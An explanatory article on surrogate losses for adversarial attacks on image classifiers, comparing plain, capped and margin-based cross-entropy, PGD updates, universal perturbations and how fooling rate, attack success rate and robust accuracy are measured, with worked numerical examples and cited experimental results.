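# Loss functions for adversarial attacks: plain, capped and bounded cross-entropy, and their effect on fooling rate

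## What does an attack loss stand in for, and how is success counted?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The attacker cares about how many images the classifier gets wrong. Gradient-based search, the standard method, does not work on that count directly, so attacks instead optimise a smooth quantity called the surrogate loss.

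The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives the correct class. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so an attack can keep raising its loss on an image that the model already gets wrong, without increasing the number of images fooled. Some researchers therefore cap cross-entropy at a fixed value, and others use losses that level off by themselves.

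### Classifiers, targets and budgets

A neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes ends by computing one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves order. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4, 3 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the answer is "cat" and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. An attacker who wants an error has to change pixels until the logit for dog or fox is larger than the logit for cat.

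An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the untargeted attack as strictly weaker, a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

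The attacker also works within a budget, a limit on the size of the perturbation. The most common limit uses the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With the limit epsilon (ε) at 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can end up between 110 and 130, and all pixels can change at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, chose 10 because it is small compared with the images, whose average l-infinity norm is about 250. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

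A limit of 10 is more than an attack usually needs when it computes a separate perturbation for each image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a limit of 2 is often enough for such attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks that use a single perturbation for all images generally need the larger limit.

### Why the count needs a surrogate

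For a single image, the error is a step function of the logits. It is 0 as long as the correct class has the highest logit and 1 as soon as another class passes it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which class is highest, so the gradient of the error is zero nearly everywhere. At the point where another class overtakes the correct one, the error jumps and has no gradient. In the cat example, an attack that narrows the gap between the cat and dog logits from 1 to 0.1 is close to changing the prediction, but the error is still 0. The average error over thousands of images is also a step function, with more steps.

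According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues posed the earliest attack as finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The constraint that the change must produce that label was very hard to handle, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, for which cross-entropy is a common choice.

Classifiers have long been trained on a smooth loss in place of the error count, and this comes with a guarantee. If another class wins, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore never below the error (1 for a misclassified input, 0 otherwise), and minimising it also limits the error. An attacker, however, maximises the loss, and a higher upper bound implies nothing about the error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object in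 *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even a perturbation that maximises the surrogate perfectly may produce no error.

Their example is easy to put into numbers. Take 1,000 classes and two possible perturbations of one image:

- Perturbation A leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.0011, one other class with 0.0009 and all the rest with 0.0010. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is about 6.8.
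- Perturbation B leaves the correct class with 0.4999 and gives a single wrong class 0.5001. The answer is wrong, and the cross-entropy is about 0.69.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the error that B would cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, repeats the general argument. The argument is mathematically correct, but it shows only that maximising cross-entropy can miss an available error. Experiments are needed to find out how often an attacker faces such a choice with a trained network.

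For one image, the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit avoids this defect, because it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Robey and colleagues prove that a perturbation that maximizes this gap also solves the attacker's original problem, provided the search finds the true maximum. The equivalence holds for each image separately, but when many images share a perturbation and the attacker adds up their gaps, one very large gap can outweigh several small ones, so the sum is again only a surrogate for the number of images fooled.

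### The PGD update for one image

Most attacks that use gradients are variants of projected gradient descent, PGD for short. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update for an image x with correct label y as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

x_(t+1) = Π [ x_t + α · sign( ∇_x L(x_t, y) ) ]

L is the surrogate loss, and ∇_x L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set by moving any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In practice the attack also keeps pixel values within the valid range. The method is called "descent" although it increases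 the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss. In a targeted attack, the loss refers to the chosen class, and the step is reversed to make that class more probable.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. PGD takes many smaller steps and often starts at a random point within the budget.

Because the sign function discards size, doubling the loss on a single image leaves every step unchanged. Only the directions matter.

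There is good evidence that PGD is effective at maximizing cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues took five examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The end points were far apart, but the final losses for a given image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that other gradient-based methods will not find much better maxima. This does not answer Robey's objection that a high loss need not mean an error, because a search can maximize the surrogate loss every time without changing the predicted label.

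### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change, written δ here, that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea with two requirements: δ must stay within the budget, and it must change the predicted label of most natural images. Their algorithm maximised no averaged loss. It started from δ = 0 and took the training images one at a time:

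1. Add the current δ to the image. If the label already differs from the label of the clean image, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries the perturbed image to the decision boundary, where two classes tie.
3. Add that extra change to δ and project the sum back onto the budget.

The algorithm made several passes over the training images and stopped once δ changed the labels of a large enough share of them.

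Step 2 relied on DeepFool, an existing attack on single images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation. For each rival class, DeepFool computes the difference between the rival's score and the current class's score, and the gradient of that difference. It divides the absolute difference by the length of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with that rival, assuming the boundary is flat. It then moves the image towards the nearest boundary, and repeats the step because real boundaries curve. The result often lies exactly on the boundary, so the software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) multiplies the perturbation by a factor slightly above 1 to push the image across.

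Once an image has crossed the decision boundary, it contributes nothing further unless a later update moves it back. The algorithm has no term that grows as the model's confidence in a wrong class increases, which makes it a useful comparison for methods based on cross-entropy.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this algorithm to compute perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, with an l-infinity limit of 10. On 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used, the perturbations changed between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of labels, depending on the network. Perturbations computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. So a high rate of label changes does not require cross-entropy or any other averaged loss.

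The drawbacks lay elsewhere. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the DeepFool step inside the loop makes the method slow and that nothing guarantees convergence. They replaced it with an ordinary optimisation problem over N training images:

maximise over δ: (1/N) · Σ_i ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the loss on one image. The PGD update carries over, with an average over a batch B of images inside the sign function:

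δ ← Π [ δ + α · sign( (1/|B|) · Σ_(i in B) ∇_δ ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i) ) ]

They report that learning a perturbation this way is 13 times faster than with the 2016 algorithm.

The attack averages the gradients across images before taking the sign, so the size of each image's gradient affects the shared update, whereas with a single image it had no effect on the step. Suppose three images have gradients of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9 at one pixel. Making the pixel brighter would raise two of the three losses, but the average gradient is about −0.23, so the pixel becomes darker. The size of an image's gradient depends partly on the network and partly on the loss function, and the loss function's contribution is the image's gradient weight. With plain cross-entropy, a single image could in principle push the average loss towards infinity, which is why Shafahi and colleagues propose a capped version as a better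 surrogate.

The optimiser also affects how far an attack lowers accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, the same researchers raised cross-entropy with four optimisers against a network with 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Plain stochastic gradient ascent, which keeps the size of the averaged gradient instead of taking its sign, left the network with 42.56% accuracy. PGD left it with 13.79%, and the other two methods came within a percentage point of PGD. A comparison of two losses should therefore use the same optimiser for both, or a difference caused by the step rule may look like an effect of the loss.

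### What counts as a success

The figures above come in two currencies, label changes and accuracy, and the difference is larger than it looks.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. It can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. The targeted fooling rate is the share of images that end up in the attacker's chosen class. Weng and colleagues exclude images of that class from the calculation, since they don't need an attack to end up there.

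Other measures use the correct labels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, define the attack success rate as the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy, which they call adversarial accuracy, is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The two are linked:

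robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

These measures can give different results on as few as ten images. Suppose a model classifies eight of the ten correctly. After an attacker adds a universal perturbation, the model still gets three of those eight right but gets the other five wrong. Of the two images it had already misclassified, one keeps the same wrong label and the other is now classified correctly by chance.

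| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (5 + 1) / 10 | 60% |
| Attack success rate on initially correct images | 5 / 8 | 62.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Accuracy on all ten perturbed images | (3 + 1) / 10 | 40% |
| Loss of accuracy | 80% − 40% | 40 points |

The image that became correctly classified raises the fooling rate because its label changed, but it reduces the loss of accuracy because the model now gets it right. It also makes robust accuracy differ from plain accuracy on the perturbed images. An attacker who perturbs images individually can avoid this case by skipping images the model already misclassifies, but a universal perturbation is applied to every image, including those.

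The targeted fooling rate can also differ. If the target is "owl" and one of the three unaffected images shows an owl, the rate is measured over 9 images. If the model classifies four of the five newly misclassified images as "owl", the rate is 4 out of 9, or about 44%.

Papers do not use these names consistently. In *SAIPAS*, a 2025 study of attacks on radar image recognition, Lemeire, Law and colleagues cite the 2016 paper on universal perturbations for the term "fooling rate" but compute the share of initially correct images that become wrong. In the ten-image example, their measure would give 62.5%, while the 2016 definition gives 60%. The difference hardly matters in their own setting, because their main target network has a test accuracy of 99.6%, so the two definitions can differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the same point more generally,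 noting that different definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows.

ImageNet classifiers make many more errors on clean images, so figures for attacks on them should be compared only when they measure the same thing, even if they share a name. Accuracy before and after an attack does, however, put bounds on the fooling rate, the share of predicted labels that change. If accuracy falls from a to b, the fooling rate is at least a − b. At least a + b − 1 of the images must have been classified correctly both times, so the fooling rate is at most 2 − a − b, or 100% if that sum is larger. PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.79%, so the fooling rate must lie between 81.4% and 91.0%. If an ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 75% to 20%, the fooling rate could be anything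 from 55% to 100%. Two attacks therefore can't be ranked by comparing a fooling rate of 78% on one such model with an accuracy of 20% on another.

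## How does plain cross-entropy steer a perturbation?

PGD uses a loss only through its gradient. Writing the cross-entropy of an image with correct class y in terms of the logits gives

L = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term has derivative −1 with respect to z_y. The second has derivative exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) with respect to any logit z_i, which is the softmax probability p_i. So

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every wrong class i

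The gradient is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 3 and 0, the gradient is −0.28 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for fox. The perturbation therefore raises the loss mainly by lowering the cat logit and raising the dog logit, while the fox logit has little effect.

An attacker changes pixels, so each logit's own gradient with respect to the pixels also enters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the result. Because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the correct class, their formula can be regrouped as

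∇_x L = (1 − p) · Σ_(i≠y) q_i · (∇_x z_i − ∇_x z_y), with q_i = p_i / (1 − p)

Each bracket is the direction in pixel space that closes the gap between the correct class and one wrong class. The shares q_i add up to 1, so the sum is an average of these directions, weighted toward the likelier wrong classes. The factor 1 − p in front is the gradient weight of cross-entropy.

### The weight 1 − p

A few cases with three classes, the first of them correct, show how the weight behaves:

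| Logits | Predicted class | Cross-entropy | Weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | correct | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| (4, 3, 0) | correct | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| (5, 5, 0) | tie | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| (0, 10, 0) | wrong | 10.0 | 0.99995 |
| (0, 20, 0) | wrong | 20.0 | 1.00000 |

If the images in the first and fourth rows share a perturbation, the loss gives the already fooled image about 11,000 times the weight of the one still classified correctly by a safe margin. The images' actual contributions also depend on how strongly their logits change with the pixels, which can widen or narrow that ratio.

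Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the logits is bounded. No component exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the absolute values add up to 2(1 − p), which is at most 2. In the last two rows, going from (0, 10, 0) to (0, 20, 0) doubles the loss but leaves the weight practically unchanged. A badly misclassified image can therefore dominate the average loss, but its weight in the update levels off. A fooled image has p of at most one half, so its weight lies between 0.5 and 1, and two fooled images can differ in weight by at most a factor of two. The large differences in weight are between fooled images and confidently correct ones.

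An image with a low weight can also be close to the decision boundary. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes cross-entropy and its gradient but not the model's predictions. Tripling the cat photograph's logits to 12, 9 and 0 cuts its weight from 0.28 to 0.05, although the same pixel changes would fool the model.

For a single image, the sign step in PGD discards the weight 1 − p, so only the average direction matters. The exception is when 1 − p is so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, as happens with some defended models. The average direction can still misdirect an attack.

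### What a loss value proves

A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2. With K classes, a correctly classified image has a loss below ln K, because the correct class can have the highest probability only if that probability is above 1/K. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove both limits in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* and show that neither can be tightened. A loss below ln 2 therefore guarantees a correct label and a loss above ln K guarantees an error, while a loss in between is compatible with either.

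With two classes, the limits are equal, so the cross-entropy of an image is enough to determine whether the model classifies it correctly. With ten classes, an image with a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet this range extends to 6.91.

Inside that range, a perturbation that gives a higher loss can be a worse attack, even with only three classes. If the first class is correct, probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) give a loss of 0.92 and a correct label, while (0.48, 0.52, 0) give a loss of only 0.73 and an error. The first perturbation took more probability from the correct class but split it between the other two, so neither ended up more probable than the correct class.

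*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a trained network in which the perturbation with the higher loss did not change the label. The paper compares two perturbations of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a limit of 8. The first left the correct class with a probability of 30.25% and a loss of 1.196, but the network still classified the image correctly because the strongest rival class had only 20.24%. The second left the correct class with 34.74%, and therefore a lower loss of 1.057, but the label changed because a single rival had 57.45%. The strongest rival held 29% of the probability outside the correct class in the first version and 88% in the second.

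This single image shows that such cases occur, but not how common they are. There is some reason to expect only the milder ones. At a loss of L, the correct class has probability e^(−L), and the label survives only if every other class has less. At a loss of 5, the remaining 99.3% must therefore be spread over at least 148 other classes. An ImageNet model could do this, but its output would have to be very flat, whereas Liu's case needed only a few moderately likely classes.

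### Why the highest loss can leave the label correct

Robey and colleagues back up their objection with a classifier for which the highest cross-entropy within the budget leaves the label correct. It has two inputs and three classes, and its logits are

z = (−x₂, −x₁, x₁)

The clean input (0, −1) gives logits of (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

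Classes 2 and 3 start out equally likely, so their terms in the gradient formula pull x₁ in opposite directions with equal strength and cancel. Only the direction that lowers the correct logit is left. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves straight along x₂ and ends at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the label is still correct. The cross-entropy there is about 0.97, and Robey and colleagues check that no allowed perturbation gives a higher value, so the search has not simply got stuck.

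An attack on class 3 alone moves diagonally instead, by 0.57 in each input. It lowers the correct logit less, to 0.43, but raises the class 3 logit to 0.57, enough to cause an error. The cross-entropy is only about 0.92, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly fails here even though the attack on class 3 succeeds.

This example depends on the Euclidean limit, under which movement along x₁ uses up distance that could have gone into x₂. If each input could instead change by up to 0.8 independently, as under the l-infinity limit, cross-entropy would be highest at a corner of the allowed square, with logits of (0.2, −0.8, 0.8) or its mirror image, and the attack would succeed. Other classifiers can produce the same conflict even under an l-infinity limit.

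Robey and colleagues conclude that in adversarial training, where a network learns from perturbed images, the attacker and defender should use different loss functions. The defender can keep cross-entropy, but the attacker needs to maximize a lower bound on the error, or the error itself in a form that gradient methods can handle. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the two sides no longer have exactly opposite objectives.

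### The margin-based attack and its results

Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class. Each search increases the wrong class's logit relative to the correct class's, projecting the perturbation back onto the budget after every step. BETA then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference between the two logits. Because each search involves only one wrong class, the wrong classes cannot cancel each other out. The attack needs K − 1 searches per image, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and would be 999 on ImageNet.

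Robey and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, against small networks they had trained adversarially with four methods. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack at the best and last training checkpoints. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Training method | PGD, 40 steps: best / last | BETA, 10 steps per class: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42.66% / 1.62% | 40.30% / 0.04% |
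| PGD | 45.91% / 39.45% | 43.64% / 40.21% |
| TRADES | 47.76% / 42.92% | 44.31% / 40.97% |
| MART | 48.41% / 41.55% | 44.81% / 41.22% |

On the best checkpoints, BETA lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points more than PGD did. On the last checkpoints its lead was smaller, and against the PGD-trained network it was weaker than PGD. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because BETA took 90 gradient steps per image to PGD's 40 and had nine chances to find an error instead of one.

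A second test compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, is a common standard for measuring robustness. The networks kept between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points more accuracy under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most 17 images in a test set of 10,000, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. Robey and colleagues rightly present this as matching the best available attack without its complexity.

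The test is weaker evidence against cross-entropy, because AutoAttack does not rely on cross-entropy alone. Like BETA, its component APGD-T goes through the wrong classes one by one and uses a loss built on logit gaps. With the same 30 steps, APGD-T was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine networks. The test supports the claim that a plain optimiser works well once the attack has a suitable target.

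### How often cross-entropy misses an error

APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, allows a cleaner comparison because the loss can be changed while the search stays fixed. One variant uses cross-entropy and another uses their DLR loss, which divides the gap between logits by another logit difference. Le and colleagues ran both on one network for each of three datasets. Accuracy under attack was 58.39% on CIFAR-10, 33.55% on CIFAR-100 and 29.36% on ImageNet with cross-entropy, and 57.61%, 28.85% and 27.34% with DLR. Cross-entropy was the weaker attack on all three, since it left accuracy 0.8, 4.7 and 2.0 points higher.

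The failure does occur, but only on a small minority of images, at least on these networks. That minority was larger on the two datasets with more classes, as the widening range between ln 2 and ln K would suggest. It did not grow steadily with the number of classes, though, and three different networks can't establish a trend.

Liu and colleagues' measurements show that which loss is stronger also varies. They too ran both variants of APGD on CIFAR-10. Against a network trained with MART, switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss raised the error rate from 46.81% to 50.36%. Against one trained with another defence, HAT, the switch made almost no difference (47.04% and 47.08%). With a Euclidean budget, cross-entropy produced a higher error rate than DLR against the HAT network (75.12% and 74.22%).

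These figures don't show how many misses come from the cause that Robey and colleagues identify. Their argument concerns the true maximum of the loss, but a real attack can also miss an error because it stops short of that maximum, and one loss may be easier to maximize than another. Mądry's finding that repeated PGD runs end at similar losses makes poor searching a less likely explanation for cross-entropy's misses, but doesn't rule it out.

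### Replies to the objection

Le and colleagues come closest to a reply, though they accept the objection and extend it to the proposed remedy. They conclude that the only losses that always rank classifiers in the same order as their error under attack are the error itself, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that may depend on the label, so no smooth loss qualifies. For cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, they prove that a classifier an attacker can fool on nearly every input may have a lower worst-case average loss than one the attacker can never fool. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and the error count rank in opposite orders.

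This is consistent with Robey and colleagues, whose guarantee for the margin covers one image and one fixed classifier. Le and colleagues compare classifiers by an average over many inputs, and the guarantee does not hold for averages. The same problem arises with a universal perturbation. Suppose one perturbation pushes 99 of 100 images past the boundary, each with a margin of 0.01, and leaves the last image correctly classified with a margin of −100. Another leaves all 100 images correctly classified, each with a margin of −0.001. The average margin is about −0.99 for the first and −0.001 for the second, so an attacker who maximises the average margin picks the second, even though it fools the classifier on none of the images.

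Robey and colleagues also object to training networks against a misaligned attacker. They argue that it leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. Training against BETA largely removed that fall. Under APGD, the last checkpoint of a network trained with ten-step BETA kept 44.12% accuracy, compared with 42.62% after PGD training. But the best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 44.32% and 44.36%, so stopping PGD training at the right moment gave about the same robustness.

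Theoretical results on training are also less discouraging. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a result by Frank that it is rather atypical for minimising a worst-case surrogate to fail to minimise the worst-case error. The result assumes that the data distribution has a density and that the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. It covers only two classes, where rival classes cannot conflict, so it does not address the objection to cross-entropy as an attack loss.

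### What cross-entropy can reach in a targeted attack

A targeted attack lowers −ln p_c, where c is the attacker's chosen class, instead of raising −ln p. This loss cannot fall below zero, so it is bounded in the direction the attacker moves it. Its gradient weight is 1 − p_c, which is large at the start and shrinks as the attack succeeds.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, follow an image through three regions of the model's output:

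- While the model gives some other class at least 90%, the gradient is close to the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's. Each step both lowers the current class and raises the target, at nearly full weight.
- When no class has 90%, the gradient is a mixture of such differences over all the other classes. Their weights add up to less than 1, and the attack slows down.
- Once the target has at least 90%, the gradient tends towards zero.

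In the last region, the weight is still 0.1 at exactly 90% and vanishes only gradually. If a single rival remains, the weight falls tenfold each time the gap between the target's logit and the rival's grows by about 2.3.

Ozbulak and colleagues compare plain cross-entropy with two losses that use logits. The plain logit loss raises the target's logit and ignores the rest. Its gradient does not depend on the probabilities, so it does not shrink as the target becomes more probable, but early in the attack this loss does nothing to lower the current class's logit. The other loss, from Carlini and Wagner's attack, uses the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

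Two experiments compared the losses on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, using 1,000 adversarial examples per loss and counting the iterations until the prediction changed to the target. In one, all losses used the same step multiplier. In the other, every step was rescaled so that each loss added the same total perturbation per iteration.

| Loss | Mean iterations, same multiplier | Mean iterations, same perturbation per step |
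|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Logit of the target | 134 | 80 |
| Gap to the strongest rival | 126 | 95 |

With equal perturbation, the sign version, which is the kind of step PGD takes, went from fastest to slowest. It had seemed fast because taking the sign turns even tiny gradient entries into full-sized changes, which makes the steps larger. Plain cross-entropy was the fastest and also needed the least total Euclidean perturbation. The standard deviations were large (28 iterations for cross-entropy and 47 to 52 for the others), but the averages don't support the idea that cross-entropy is a poor loss for changing a label.

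Cross-entropy's weakness appeared after the label had changed. Over 250 iterations, the target's logit levelled off with both cross-entropy versions but kept rising with the logit losses. It levelled off because the steps shrank and, eventually, the numbers became too small for the computer to represent. Ozbulak and colleagues call this a mathematical limit, which is slightly too strong, because in exact arithmetic the gradient is never quite zero and its sign would still give a full step.

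The limit does not lower the targeted fooling rate on the attacked model, because an image in that region already counts as a success. It could matter if the perturbation also has to work against a defence or on another model. Ozbulak and colleagues expect cross-entropy to do worse in those cases, but they measured speed, perturbation size and how easily other networks detect the perturbations, and did not test transfer to other models.

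In an untargeted attack, the low weights come at the start instead, while the model confidently classifies the image correctly. The gradient is weakest then and grows as the correct class loses probability. After the label has changed, the weight keeps rising towards 1, so plain cross-entropy goes on pushing an image that already counts as fooled.

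## What does capping cross-entropy change when one perturbation must fool many images?

A universal perturbation has a limited size and must work on many images, so pushing one image further than needed to fool the model can make the attack less effective on the others. This problem doesn't arise when each image has its own perturbation.

Two groups described this problem independently in 2018. Shafahi and colleagues consider the worst case, in which a perturbation drives the average loss to infinity by fooling a single image. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) note that the best perturbation usually differs from image to image, so a shared perturbation has to favor some images over others. Because the loss has no upper limit, they expect a "winner-takes-all tendency", with very confident errors on some images and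 correct predictions on the rest.

Both groups chose the same remedy, which is to replace the loss ℓ on each image with

min(ℓ, β)

where β is a fixed cap. Shafahi and colleagues use a cap of 9, and Mummadi and colleagues use −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

Mummadi and colleagues use the cap in a defence that splits each training batch into small groups of images, computes one shared perturbation per group and trains the network on the perturbed images. They cap only the loss that the attacker maximises, and the network still learns from the uncapped loss. Capping the network's loss too would harm training, because the gradient would be zero on the images that the network gets most wrong.

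### An example with four images

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can choose one of two perturbations to apply to all four images in a set. A loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees an error, and a loss near zero means a confident correct prediction.

| Perturbation | Losses | Images fooled | Plain mean | Mean with cap 9 | Mean with cap 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
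| B | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.21 |

An attacker who maximises the plain mean picks A, but with either cap the attacker picks B, which fools three times as many images. With the lower cap, B's mean is exactly three times A's because every fooled image counts the same.

A cap of 9 reduces the problem without removing it. If B produced losses of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, it would still fool three images, but its capped mean would be 1.88 and A would again score higher. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary can have a loss as low as ln 2, so one image at a cap of 9 can add as much to the mean as 13 such images. With a cap of 1.61, it can add at most as much as 2.3 of them.

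The lower cap also has a weakness, because it can favor a perturbation that fools no images over B, which fools three. For example, a third perturbation might give all four images a loss of 1.5. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.22, and if the other nine classes share the rest equally, all four predictions are still correct. An attacker using the low cap would still choose this perturbation, because its mean loss is 1.5 and B's is 1.21. With a cap of 9, B has a much higher mean loss than the third perturbation.

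For a given network and a fixed budget, the loss can't reach infinity, because the allowed images form a bounded set and the network's logits stay bounded on it. When one wrong class dominates, cross-entropy is about equal to the gap between that class's logit and the correct one, so a loss of 40 needs a gap of about 40. Anything as extreme as A may therefore be possible on some networks but not on others.

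The CIFAR-10 test by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that maximizing plain cross-entropy does not usually produce a perturbation that works on only a few images. They mention no cap in that test, yet PGD reduced the network's accuracy to below 14%, which a perturbation of that kind could not have done.

Mummadi and colleagues' attack on an undefended classifier may explain it. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, their untargeted universal perturbation sent nearly all images to the same wrong class. If one wrong class works for most images, the images' gradients probably agree at many pixels, with less competition between them than the argument assumes. The networks they had trained adversarially spread their errors over more classes. Competition may be stronger in those networks, in which case a cap would have more to correct.

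### The capped update, step by step

Below the cap, min(ℓ, β) is just ℓ and has the same gradient. Above the cap it is constant, so its gradient is zero. In terms of the probability p of the correct class, the gradient weight of an image is

1 − p while p > e^(−β), and 0 once p < e^(−β)

At exactly β the function has a kink and no gradient, but a loss almost never lands on that value. One PGD update of a universal perturbation δ then works as follows:

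1. The attacker adds δ to each image in the batch and computes the losses.
2. Every image with a loss above β gets a gradient of zero.
3. The attacker averages the gradients over the batch. Only the images below the cap affect the direction.
4. The attacker takes the sign of the average, moves each pixel by the step α and projects δ back onto the budget.
5. In the next pass, the attacker computes the losses again. An image whose loss has fallen below β contributes again.

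In the earlier example with gradients of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9 at one pixel, the third image made the pixel darker. If the third image has a loss of 12 and the cap is 9, its gradient becomes zero, so the average becomes positive and the pixel becomes brighter, which lowers the third image's loss. If that loss falls below 9, the −0.9 returns and the pixel darkens again. The loss of an image that conflicts with the others may therefore hover around the cap.

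The 2016 algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also skips images it has already fooled, but it decides which to skip based on the label. The cap uses the loss instead, so the two tests can give different results for the same image.

The step-by-step view slightly changes the winner-takes-all argument, which compares loss values, whereas PGD follows gradients. The gradient weight levels off at 1, so an image with a loss of 40 contributes hardly more to the gradient than one with a loss of 5. The search stays near perturbation A because the three correctly classified images have weights close to zero, so almost the whole gradient comes from the image that is already fooled.

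Once the cap removes that image, only the three small gradients determine the direction of the update. This works well with PGD because of the sign function. Suppose the fooled image contributes −1 at some pixel and an image still classified correctly with high confidence contributes +0.0001. The sum is negative without the cap but +0.0001 with it, and the sign function turns that small value into a full step of α in the direction that helps fool the second image. Plain gradient ascent would move the pixel by only 0.0001 times the step size, so progress on that image would be very slow. The cap can therefore have a large effect with PGD and almost none with plain gradient ascent.

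However, a full-sized step from a tiny gradient can cancel a useful step from another batch. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give an example in which one pixel has a gradient of 0.70 in one batch and −0.01 in the next. The sign function makes the two steps equal in size, so they cancel, although the gradients sum to 0.69. They criticise sign steps on small batches in general, not the cap. But a batch in which most images are above the cap is likely to produce similarly small gradients, and its step could undo useful progress from another batch.

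### When a whole batch is above the cap

If every image in a batch has a loss above β, the average gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves δ unchanged. Momentum methods and the Adam optimiser can still move δ, because their updates also use gradients from earlier batches.

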